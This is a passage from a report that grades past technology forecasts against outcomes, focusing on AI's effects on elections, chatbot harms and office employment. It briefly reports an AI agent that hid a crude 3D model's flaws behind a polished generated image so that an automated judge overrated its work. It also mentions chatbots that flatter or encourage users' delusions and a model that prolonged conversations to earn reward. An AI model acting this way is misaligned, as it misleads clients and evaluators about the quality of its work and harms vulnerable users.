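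### Effects that nobody has measured

Kokotajlo said he had "huge error bars" on how much AI propaganda there is. He thought it might be as influential as he had predicted without anyone realising, or it might be negligible. The people who run fake accounts don't publish their results, and platforms rarely share their data. OpenAI could describe the Iranian operation because the operatives used ChatGPT. A group running a model on its own computers would leave no such record.

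A large hidden effect on votes is unlikely, because it would mean that secret propagandists had succeeded where well-funded campaigns usually fail. A hidden effect on what people think others believe is easier to imagine. Kokotajlo admitted that he reads Reddit comments to gauge public opinion, even though he knows that bots could have written them.

At least for deceptive AI fakes in 2024, forecasts therefore most likely erred by overestimating the direct effect on voters. The next most likely error was overestimating how quickly the fakes would be adopted. Both are errors about the initial shock. This conclusion is fairly secure for deepfakes in national elections, where several independent reviews agree, but much less secure for covert text. It also assumes that propaganda must get voters' attention before it can influence them. In a survey reported by Xinhua, one in five American voters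 planned to use AI to look into a race in the 2026 midterms, and twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary. Political groups have begun to track chatbots' answers about candidates and look for ways to change them. If they succeed, propaganda will reach voters in answers to their own questions, and voters' limited attention will protect them less.

### Harms that few people foresaw

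While experts were watching for election fakes, chatbots caused other problems. In a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that most observers did not expect AI companions to become popular or flattering chatbots to harm some users. The harm includes what the press calls "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot appears to encourage a user's delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users, though many of them would have been ill without a chatbot.

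Kokotajlo came closer to this than most. His story for 2024 included lonely people whose only friend was a chatbot they believed to be conscious, but he treated them as a stereotype that would dampen enthusiasm for AI. It also included a model that prolonged conversations because its makers had rewarded it for longer ones, but he treated this as a mistake that companies would easily correct.

The warnings also did some damage. During Britain's 2024 election, people saw one candidate's edited-looking profile picture and wrongly decided that he was an AI invention. The candidate received online abuse, according to Stockwell, who partly blames exaggerated talk about AI and elections. People also made pornographic deepfakes of female British politicians, which may discourage women from standing for office even if they change no votes.

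## Office jobs since ChatGPT

It is too early to call the best-known forecast about AI and office work wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports an interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent in one to five years. The article appeared on 28 May 2025, so the forecast runs until May 2030.

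Amodei's warning makes two claims, one about job losses and one about unemployment. The loss of half the jobs would include those of workers who later found other work, while the unemployment rate counts only people who are still looking. If people adapted quickly, Amodei could be right about the jobs and wrong about unemployment.

According to Axios, Amodei and others expected employers to stop creating jobs and stop replacing people who left. Then, "almost overnight", employers would replace existing staff with AI agents, programs that can carry out long pieces of work on their own. Amodei hoped his warning would make governments and companies prepare, which might have prevented the losses he predicted. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was still calling for wage insurance and a universal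 basic income in June 2026, so government preparation probably doesn't explain the low unemployment so far.

People often cite an earlier study, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), as a forecast, but it did not make one. It estimated that 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and that about 19 per cent could have at least half affected. It gave no timeline and did not separate tasks that AI would help people do from tasks it would take over. Human raters and GPT-4 assessed whether access to a language model would substantially cut the time each task took. They judged that a language model alone would do so for about 15 per cent of tasks, and a model with extra software built around it for 47 to 56 per cent, so most of the exposure depended on products that companies had yet to build.

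### Capability and the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole paid projects alone, which is harder than helping a worker finish a task faster. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers and included animations, floor plans, product designs and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's.

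In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for the newest version, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise to 15.8 per cent came from better equipment around the models, as the Center gave agents a full desktop with professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work.

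A company can't easily tell which projects have succeeded. When one client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and hid its flaws with a good-looking image from an image generator. Human judges put GPT-5.5's pass rate at 6.25 per cent, but an automated judge that didn't reliably open and inspect the files estimated it at 17.9 per cent.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of each acceptable project. Each Fable 5 attempt had a budget of up to $150, so at a 15.8 per cent pass rate an acceptable project could cost as much as $950, excluding the cost of checking which attempts were acceptable. At a 41.3 per cent pass rate, the figure would be about $360, which is less than the average human price of $633 but more than the median.

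The index is a poor estimate of K for office jobs as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people and work whose results take time to judge, and they included a disproportionate amount of design work. Much office work consists of small requests from colleagues, with many of the instructions left unsaid. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that Claude could not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET. Still, the index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months, so most of the employment data available so far describe the effects of much weaker AI.

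### Many users, uneven use

Generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review, and surveys suggest that close to half of American workers use it. That figure is a poor measure of U, because it counts both someone who asks a chatbot to tidy an email once a week and a programmer whose agents write nearly all of the code.

Software development shows that deep use takes time even when a company pushes for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that bought AI coding tools without limits on use. In June 2025 its technology chief told them to double the number of pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) that each completed. They came close ten months later. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they first used the tools and kept growing with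 practice. The gain was concentrated in newer projects, with almost none in old ones.

He and his colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, so most offices are probably slower. No equally detailed record exists for accountants or human resources departments, and *How Organizations Use AI* found wide differences even among firms that had bought the same product. Shallow adoption is therefore high, but the share of office work that AI does is uncertain and probably much lower.

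### From more code to more software

Programming is the best place to look for the direct effect (X), because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched developers who adopted AI with similar developers from a year earlier, before the newer tools had spread.

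The table gives their estimates for developers using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The last column shows the share of its original staff a company would need to produce as much as before.

| Stage of work | Output after adopting AI | Staff needed for the old output |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 6% |
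| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | 36% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 67% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 77% |

A forecaster who counted lines of code would conclude that 94 per cent of programmers were redundant. The figure would be 64 per cent based on commits, which rose by 180 per cent, and 23 per cent based on releases, which are what customers receive.

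Demirer and colleagues blame bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and launch the product, and those people have not become 17 times faster. Their model combines the output of each stage with human effort at the next. A simplified version, with one stage and equal weights, is

output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the code arriving from the AI-assisted stage and H is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it. Both equal 1 before AI. The exponent of −3 corresponds to their estimate of how badly one input replaces the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output is 1.24. With unlimited code it is only 1.26.

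The company that doubled its pull requests ran into the same bottleneck. The load on each reviewer also doubled, automated review soon covered more code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which suggests that quality held up by that crude measure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey-based study, reported that developers felt fatigued and that reviews were shallow or skipped. It also found that developers who used AI to review code had no less trouble keeping up.

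Bottlenecks make the shock smaller, but they can't explain what happened to programmers' jobs. A 23 per cent cut would have been possible if companies had wanted no more software than before. But in figures from August 2026 cited by Smith, software developers' share of the US labour force was close to its highest ever and rising. Companies must have wanted more software, or found other things for developers to do. Any extra demand did not obviously come from consumers, since Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in online stores but no increase in how much people used them. Much of the extra code may have gone into software that companies write for themselves, which their data leave out.

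### New tasks and new jobs

Some developers have new work. Smith describes them deciding what to ask an AI for, checking that it wrote what they wanted, and fitting the result into a product. Others build AI systems or look for new uses for them. This is the reinstatement effect. So far it has happened largely within an existing occupation, so developers have generally not had to retrain from scratch.

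The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, published in September 2026, estimates that AI has created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 lay-offs that employers have attributed to it since mid-2023. Two calculations add up to about that total. Employment in five industries involved in building data centres grew by about 320,000 more than the trend in construction and manufacturing would suggest. Employment of engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists grew by about 730,000 more than it would have if it had kept pace with other professions.

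Growth above trend is weak evidence that AI caused it, and The Economist accepts that AI did not create every one of those jobs. A more serious problem is that the comparison counts any extra hiring as a gain but only announced lay-offs as losses, so the 200,000 losses leave out any jobs that employers cut without lay-offs. The Economist says the gains appear to make up for weaker back-office hiring too, but gives no figure for it.

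The lay-off count may also be far too low. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 (Fortune, 2026). Across the workforce, that would be nearly 5 million people. The true figure is probably much nearer the employers' count, since 3 per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people and workers often don't know why they lost a job. But employers don't always know or admit the reason either, and the gap is too wide to put much trust in either number.

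Goldman Sachs economists reach the opposite conclusion about the net effect. They separate occupations in which AI mostly replaces people from those in which it mostly helps them, and estimate that AI reduced job growth by about 16,000 a month over a year, or about 192,000 jobs in total, and added 0.1 percentage points to the unemployment rate. Even this effect is a small fraction of what Amodei described.

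A million new jobs would not necessarily help the people who lose theirs, because the new work may require different skills. Data centres need electricians, whereas The Economist estimates that about a tenth of customer-service jobs and roughly 15 per cent of secretarial and administrative posts have disappeared since the start of 2023. Neither estimate shows what happened to displaced people in their next jobs, as the studies of telephone operators and factory workers did.

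### Employment up to November 2026

The latest national figures are weak but don't look like mass displacement. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026).

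Even if all of those missing workers counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6 per cent, less than half the bottom of Amodei's range. Many of them will have retired or left the country. Smith also points out that the share of people of prime working age who have jobs is close to a record, which would be odd if large numbers had given up looking for work.

Comparisons between occupations are more informative because they account for the general state of the economy. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab tracked the share of Americans in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI, and reported for Brookings that the shares stayed remarkably steady in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that a later update still found no link between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.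 The mix of occupations was changing about as fast as it did when computers and the internet spread. McCrory likewise found no relative rise in unemployment among people whose tasks Claude often automates. The Chicago Fed's comparison of occupations by AI applicability had found similar results up to 2024.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The main evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, and also found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent.

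Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Two details fit Amodei's account of how the losses would begin. Young people in exposed occupations were not leaving or losing their jobs more often, and the gap came from reduced hiring. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. Human resources executives described a similar pattern to researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, saying that AI's effects show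 up mainly in merged roles and avoided hiring.

The most common objection is about timing. A review published by Brookings describes research in which job postings for exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, which fits rising interest rates better than it fits ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes their estimate. This reply is fairly convincing on interest rates.

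Education is a harder problem for Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They find that young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. The fall shrinks to 9 points after they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points, which could be due to chance, after they add interest rates and remote work. If the market for young graduates weakened for some other reason, the 18-point figure overstates AI's effect. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the real effect. The data can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They also acknowledge that it is wider in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

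Unemployment figures for young people are mixed. SIEPR puts the rate for recent graduates at 5.6 per cent in early 2026 and calls the job market the hardest in years. The Economist finds that the gap between the unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 and the overall rate is close to its smallest in decades. Both can be true, since most people in that age group are not recent graduates.

### A small shock or a large one offset

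As with the 2013 estimate, quick adaptation to a large shock would have shown up as more people leaving the exposed occupations and a smaller share of the workforce in them. Neither has happened on a large scale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that departures fell in both exposed and unexposed jobs, and Yale found steady shares. So for experienced workers the data favour a small initial shock over a large one that adaptation offset. (There are exceptions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more lay-offs among exposed graduates in California.)

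Young workers may have adapted to some extent by cohort, with newcomers entering different occupations from their predecessors. Exposed occupations held about 57 per cent of the jobs in this age group, so an 11 per cent fall in those jobs cut the group's employment by about 6.3 per cent. Growth in less exposed occupations added back 4.3 per cent. If all of that growth were a response to AI, A would be about two thirds. A was probably much lower, because most of the added jobs would likely have appeared anyway. Employment in less exposed occupations grew by between 5 and 16 per cent at every age, so the 10 per cent growth among young workers was not unusual.

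It is harder to say which part of the shock was small. For most of the period, agents could finish almost no projects alone, few firms used AI deeply, and bottlenecks limited what that use achieved. All three matter, but there is no way to divide the error among them without a good measure of U. The figures for occupations also miss changes in what a job involves. Programmers' jobs have clearly changed in this way, so there could be more adaptation than the figures suggest.

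### Why the losses may only be delayed

The best argument that Amodei was early rather than wrong is that conditions are changing quickly. The payroll records end in June 2026, five months before an agent passed 40 per cent on the Remote Labor Index. Companies are also removing the bottlenecks. *Level Up!* quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents, which forbid people to review the code. If that works and others copy it, releases could start to rise as fast as commits.

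Bottlenecks may also protect jobs well at first and then abruptly stop protecting them. In May 2026 Amodei himself gave a more hopeful account, in which AI does 90 per cent of a job and people spend all their time on the remaining 10 per cent, becoming about ten times as productive. As with radiologists, if AI takes over a share s of the work, demand has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s) to keep everyone employed. At 20 per cent, demand must grow by a quarter, which many industries could manage. At 50 per cent it must double, and at 90 per cent it must grow tenfold. Steady employment in the early stages is therefore weak evidence about the later ones. Lichtenberg adds that such growth in demand takes time, and Amodei expects AI to move faster than any earlier technology.

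The present calm may depend on temporary conditions too. Many of the jobs AI has created are in building data centres and will last only as long as the construction boom. Employers are hiring few people but also dismissing few. A recession could increase dismissals, since companies that have to cut costs will look closely at work that software can do.

These are reasons to take the forecast seriously, but people have used the same kind of argument to excuse other late forecasts, including Hinton's about radiologists. Axios reported in May 2025 that most people expected the change to come gradually and then suddenly, "perhaps next year", and 2026 is now almost over. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) treats the hollowing-out of jobs, gradual change and new kinds of work as three possibilities that could all happen at once.

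Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs now looks more plausible than his claim about unemployment. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the gap for young workers in exposed jobs widened by 4 percentage points. At that pace it would reach about 36 per cent by May 2030, which is short of half but not extremely far off, provided that AI is the cause. Unemployment has much further to go. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rate of 10 per cent means roughly 10 million more people out of work than in November 2026. To reach that by May 2030, employers would have to dismiss about 240,000 people a month on top of the usual 1.7 million, and none of those extra people could find another job.

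In July 2026, McCrory wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. The overall rate in July 2027 won't be enough to judge this prediction, because a recession could also raise it. Departures of experienced workers from occupations exposed to AI would be a better test. These departures have been falling since 2022. If they rose without a similar rise in less exposed occupations, that would be the first good sign that employers had moved from hiring fewer people to replacing the ones they have.

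## What the cases show when compared

The table compares the forecasts in the eight cases with what happened, or with events up to late 2026 where the deadline has not yet passed. Several cases have more than one row because different forecasts, or parts of a forecast, went wrong in different ways. "Unknown" means either nobody measured the factor or nobody forecast it. For the two predicted breakdowns of the 1990s, capability means the share of systems that could fail, and adoption means how heavily people used the systems.

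Forecasters predict too much harm when they overestimate capability, adoption or the direct effect, but too little when they overestimate adaptation.

| Forecast | Capability | Adoption | Direct effect | Adaptation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment from automation (1964) | Overestimated | Overestimated | Unknown | Underestimated | Moderate |
| 47 per cent of jobs, read as a forecast of losses (2013) | Overestimated | Overestimated | Overestimated | Unknown | Moderate |
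| Radiologists (2016) | Overestimated | Overestimated | Overestimated | Unknown | Strong |
| Truck drivers (2017–18) | Overestimated | Overestimated | Unknown | Unknown | Strong |
| Telephone operators who lost their jobs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Overestimated | Moderate |
| Young women who might have become operators | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Underestimated | Moderate |
| Factory workers displaced by Chinese imports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Overestimated | Strong |
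| Dismissals of the internet (1995) | Underestimated | Underestimated | Unknown | Unknown | Moderate |
| Local newspapers (1993) | About right | Overestimated | About right | About right | Moderate |
| Travel agents (1994) | Overestimated | About right | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Online shopping (1999–2000) | About right | Overestimated | Unknown | Unknown | Strong |
| Working from home (1964–95) | About right | Overestimated | Overestimated | Unknown | Strong |
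| Collapse of the internet (1995) | Unknown | Underestimated | Overestimated | Underestimated | Moderate |
| Year 2000 bug, embedded chips and small firms | Overestimated | Unknown | Overestimated | Underestimated | Moderate |
| Year 2000 bug, large financial systems | About right | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Deepfakes in the 2024 elections | About right | Overestimated | Overestimated | Unknown | Moderate |
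| Covert AI-written propaganda (2021) | About right | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Weak |
| Entry-level office jobs (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Too early |

Forecasters most often overestimated adoption, in eight of the 18 rows. They overestimated capability in six rows and the direct effect in six, and they underestimated adaptation in four. These counts depend on how finely the cases are split into rows. If each of the eight cases counts only once, forecasters overestimated capability, adoption and the direct effect in five cases each and underestimated adaptation in three. Overestimating adoption is therefore not clearly the most common error, but underestimating adaptation is the least common of the four by either count.

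Errors about adoption stand out in the five rows with the strongest evidence. In four of them, forecasters expected people to take up a technology much sooner than they did, although for radiologists the larger error was about the direct effect. In the fifth, the China shock, economists overestimated adaptation.

Adaptation is unknown in 11 rows, often because few people had any harm to adapt to. With only ten driverless trucks, for example, we can't tell how quickly truckers would find other work. The low count of adaptation errors is a poor guide to how well forecasters judge adaptation, because in many of these cases the predicted harm didn't occur and adaptation was never tested.

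When many people did lose their livelihoods, as the telephone operators and factory workers did, forecasters usually overestimated adaptation. They underestimated it for the young women who came after the operators, but those women had not held the jobs that disappeared.

Forecasters both overestimated and underestimated capability, sometimes within one forecast. The 2013 estimate was too high for many jobs that mix several kinds of task, and it now looks too low for writers. Only one row in the table shows a clear underestimate of capability, but this may be because the table consists mostly of alarms, and few people raise an alarm about a technology they expect to stay weak.

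### Larger sets of forecasts

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is a useful check because someone has graded its hits and misses together. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picks out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and rates 19 as fully right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right and 7 as wrong. (The printed totals for the last two groups are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) The share that was fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. One person did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the individual ratings are shaky. The grader's impression was that the technical claims had held up better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about capability.

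His misses only partly fit the pattern in the table. He expected too much propaganda, but he far underestimated adoption, thinking that chatbots would already have most of their eventual users by 2024. Two events also happened earlier than he predicted, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and an AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025.

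In his interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said he had, if anything, slightly underestimated AI's spread through society. He accepted that he had expected new chip factories too soon, but called it a "myth" that people bullish on AI generally underestimate how long physical things take. He pointed out that his essay had predicted no self-driving cars and no wave of humanoid robots.

Panels of forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve from a 2022 tournament. The 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The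 biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that, and the experts' was 60 times. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Forecasters may be too pessimistic about software and too optimistic about industrial plants. Kokotajlo's forecast about chip factories would also fit that pattern, but two climate technologies and one set of factories are too few cases to establish a rule.

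Published AI researchers have misjudged AI too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

Even forecasts made only months ahead have dated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026. Participants forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May,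 before the survey closed, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

For this report's question, the more interesting results concern adoption.

 

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, most of them expecting rapid progress, had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were close on most technical tests. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took part, gave forecasts that were somewhat too high on the technical tests and much too low on revenue.

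Revenue is only a rough guide to adoption, because it measures what customers pay and not how much work the AI does for them. Todd also reports a more direct measure, the share of work tasks that AI assists with. Most forecasters on a panel he belonged to expected this share to be about 4 per cent by the end of 2025, and it was 5.7 per cent. Most of them also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

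If capability and adoption both ran ahead of the forecasts and the effect on jobs stayed as small as expected, then either each use of AI displaced less work or people adapted faster than the forecasters had assumed. This inference is weak because "no large effect" is an imprecise forecast, and a rise from 4 to 5.7 per cent of tasks would be hard to see in national employment figures.

Respondents to Epoch AI's survey also forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2 per cent, and the actual share was about 0.6 per cent. Public pressure is one reason governments respond, so this small piece of evidence suggests that even people worried about AI expected too much of a reaction.

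### Futurists and their graders

Professional futurists have a worse record than these panels. Dan Luu scored predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, using only those old and precise enough to judge. Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

Luu blames the forecasters' shallow knowledge of their subjects, their habit of explaining everything with one or two big ideas, and above all their confidence that exponential growth would continue. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. The American increase at the time was about 0.2 years annually. Dixon saw the price of telephone lines falling and predicted that homes would have a great many by 2005.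 Unlike Kurzweil's error, which was about capability, Dixon's was about adoption, since cheap lines gave people no reason to want so many.

For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions right, mostly on subjects he worked on. Luu admits that choosing people from memory could bias the comparison. Yegge also mostly looked only five or ten years ahead.

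Hit rates like these depend heavily on the grader. Kurzweil's admirers say 86 per cent of his predictions were right. *Assessing Kurzweil* calls him "an acceptable prognosticator", reasoning that even 30 per cent would be well above chance for predictions with so many possible outcomes. Cold Takes calls the record of older futurists "fine", with Isaac Asimov right about half the time and Robert Heinlein closer to 35 per cent. These percentages are all weak evidence, and they don't separate adoption from adaptation.

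The physicist Gerard O'Neill, one of Luu's futurists, thought most of his predecessors had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technology. The grading of Kokotajlo's essay and the recent panels fit that view fairly well. But when O'Neill applied the lesson to a technology he considered underrated, he wrongly predicted that many space colonies would exist by about 2010.

### Which forecasts people remember

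The eight cases are far from a random sample, because failed alarms make good stories and people retell them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) says it covers only "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. Hinton's forecast about radiologists was among the four misses. That is a success rate of 20 per cent, compared with 54 per cent fully right for Kokotajlo's essay. The gap may exist because Kokotajlo is a better forecaster, but it may also exist because his grader counted the dull claims that nobody would have quoted.

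People more easily forget alarms that come true, because they remember the event instead of the forecast. The telephone operators and the factory workers were certainly harmed, but neither case has a famous dated prediction to score. This explains most of the "unknown" marks in those rows.

Selection may also explain why overestimated adoption is so prominent in the table, since people who expect slow adoption rarely become known for raising an alarm. The panel members, who had to give a best estimate whether or not it made news, underestimated revenue and use at work. But the panels cover only a few years of unusually rapid growth in AI, while the table covers six decades and many technologies, so the difference could come from the period rather than from selection.

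Adaptation is probably subject to the opposite bias. When a warning leads to good preparation, the harm never happens, which removes the best evidence of how large it would have been. The repairs to large financial systems before 2000 may be the most successful adaptation in any of the cases, but their rating is "unknown".

### Hindsight

People were not bound to adapt, though it can seem so once they have. Office work now looks like the natural alternative for young women who could no longer become operators, but in the cities the Depression hit hardest, their employment fell. In early 1997, it was far from clear that internet providers would keep ahead of demand. In *Future Shock* (1970), one of the books Luu reviews, Alvin Toffler argued that rapid change was already making large numbers of people ill, and called this "the disease of change". Many readers at the time found this account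 of a failure to adapt plausible.

Obstacles also look more obvious afterwards. It is easy now to explain why a doctor still has to sign the report, but in 2016 even Gans found Hinton's argument compelling. It is therefore fairer to judge a forecaster by whether somebody had written the obstacle down beforehand than by how obvious it looks now. Schiff had done so for home working in 1979, and a published study had already measured how little of their time hospital radiologists spent reading images.

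### Late or wrong

A yes-or-no grade does not distinguish a forecast that comes true a year late from one that never comes true, but a measure of the pace of events does. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured that pace for AI 2027, the scenario they had helped to publish in April 2025. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the forecast speed, and later raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, a development forecast for two years after publication would arrive eight months late.

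On the same scale, online shopping grew at 38 per cent of the pace Forrester predicted in 1999, taking 13 years instead of five to reach the forecast share of sales. Hinton's revised date for radiology implies about a third of the pace he first predicted. All of these forecasts missed their deadlines, but a shopkeeper deciding whether to renew a lease would care a great deal whether a forecast was eight months or eight years late. The method assumes that the event will eventually happen, so it can't be used to defend the 1964 memorandum.

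Whether forecasts prove too early or too late can even depend on when the forecasters were asked. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares two surveys that asked leading researchers the same questions about AI milestones. Judged in 2023, the 2016 group had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, which looks like excellent calibration. The 2022 group had been too late on all nine of the milestones that AI had reached, some of which it had reached before the survey. The typical predicted date was three years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 one. Researchers seem to have been partly choosing a number of years ahead that sounded reasonable, and in 2016 that number happened to be about right.

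### Moving the boundary between obstacle and response

Dividing a forecast's error between shock and adaptation is partly a matter of choice, and the radiologist case shows how much can depend on that choice. Suppose Hinton's advice amounted to a forecast that AI would displace every radiologist. Generous estimates put capability at 0.36 and adoption at 0.48, which multiply to about 17 per cent. Suppose also that AI had displaced 1 per cent of radiologists, since the logarithms need a figure above zero. Capability and adoption then leave the fall from 17 per cent to 1 per cent unexplained.

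Hospitals ordered more scans, doctors kept reading images that software had already read, and some probably spent the time they saved on other duties. Adaptation explains anywhere from none to most of Hinton's error, depending on how much of this is counted as a response rather than as part of the direct effect.

| Treatment of the fall from 17 to 1 per cent | Capability | Adoption | Direct effect | Adaptation |
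|---|---|---|---|---|
| All part of the shock | 22% | 16% | 62% | 0% |
| Half shock, half response | 22% | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| All a response | 22% | 16% | 0% | 62% |

The top row is closest to the rule that an obstacle belongs to the shock if a forecaster could have found out about it in time. The requirement for a doctor's signature clearly meets that rule. Extra demand for scans is more debatable, because demand had risen after earlier improvements but nobody could be sure it would rise again. Someone who counts everything that hospitals did after 2016 as adaptation would draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts and end up near the bottom row.

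The choice between the rows affects how people apply the lesson elsewhere. The top row suggests looking for similar outcomes in other jobs with legal protection and growing demand, whereas the bottom row suggests that employers in general can absorb a capable new technology. The radiologist case alone gives much support only to the first reading.

For trucks and online shopping, moving the boundary changes little, because those forecasts failed before there was much for anyone to respond to.

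## What this implies for forecasts of advanced AI

Most of the failed forecasts overstated the initial shock. Discounting the next warning about AI by a similar amount makes sense only if the causes of those errors still apply. Machines could do less than forecasters thought, people were slow to use them, the tasks that machines couldn't do kept workers in their jobs, and new kinds of work went to people. Better AI could weaken all of these protections, though probably at different speeds.

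### What AI can do

Overestimating capability (K) is the past forecasting error least likely to recur. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of his fellow panellists, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. A forecaster who lowered every estimate of K to allow for past hype would have done badly.

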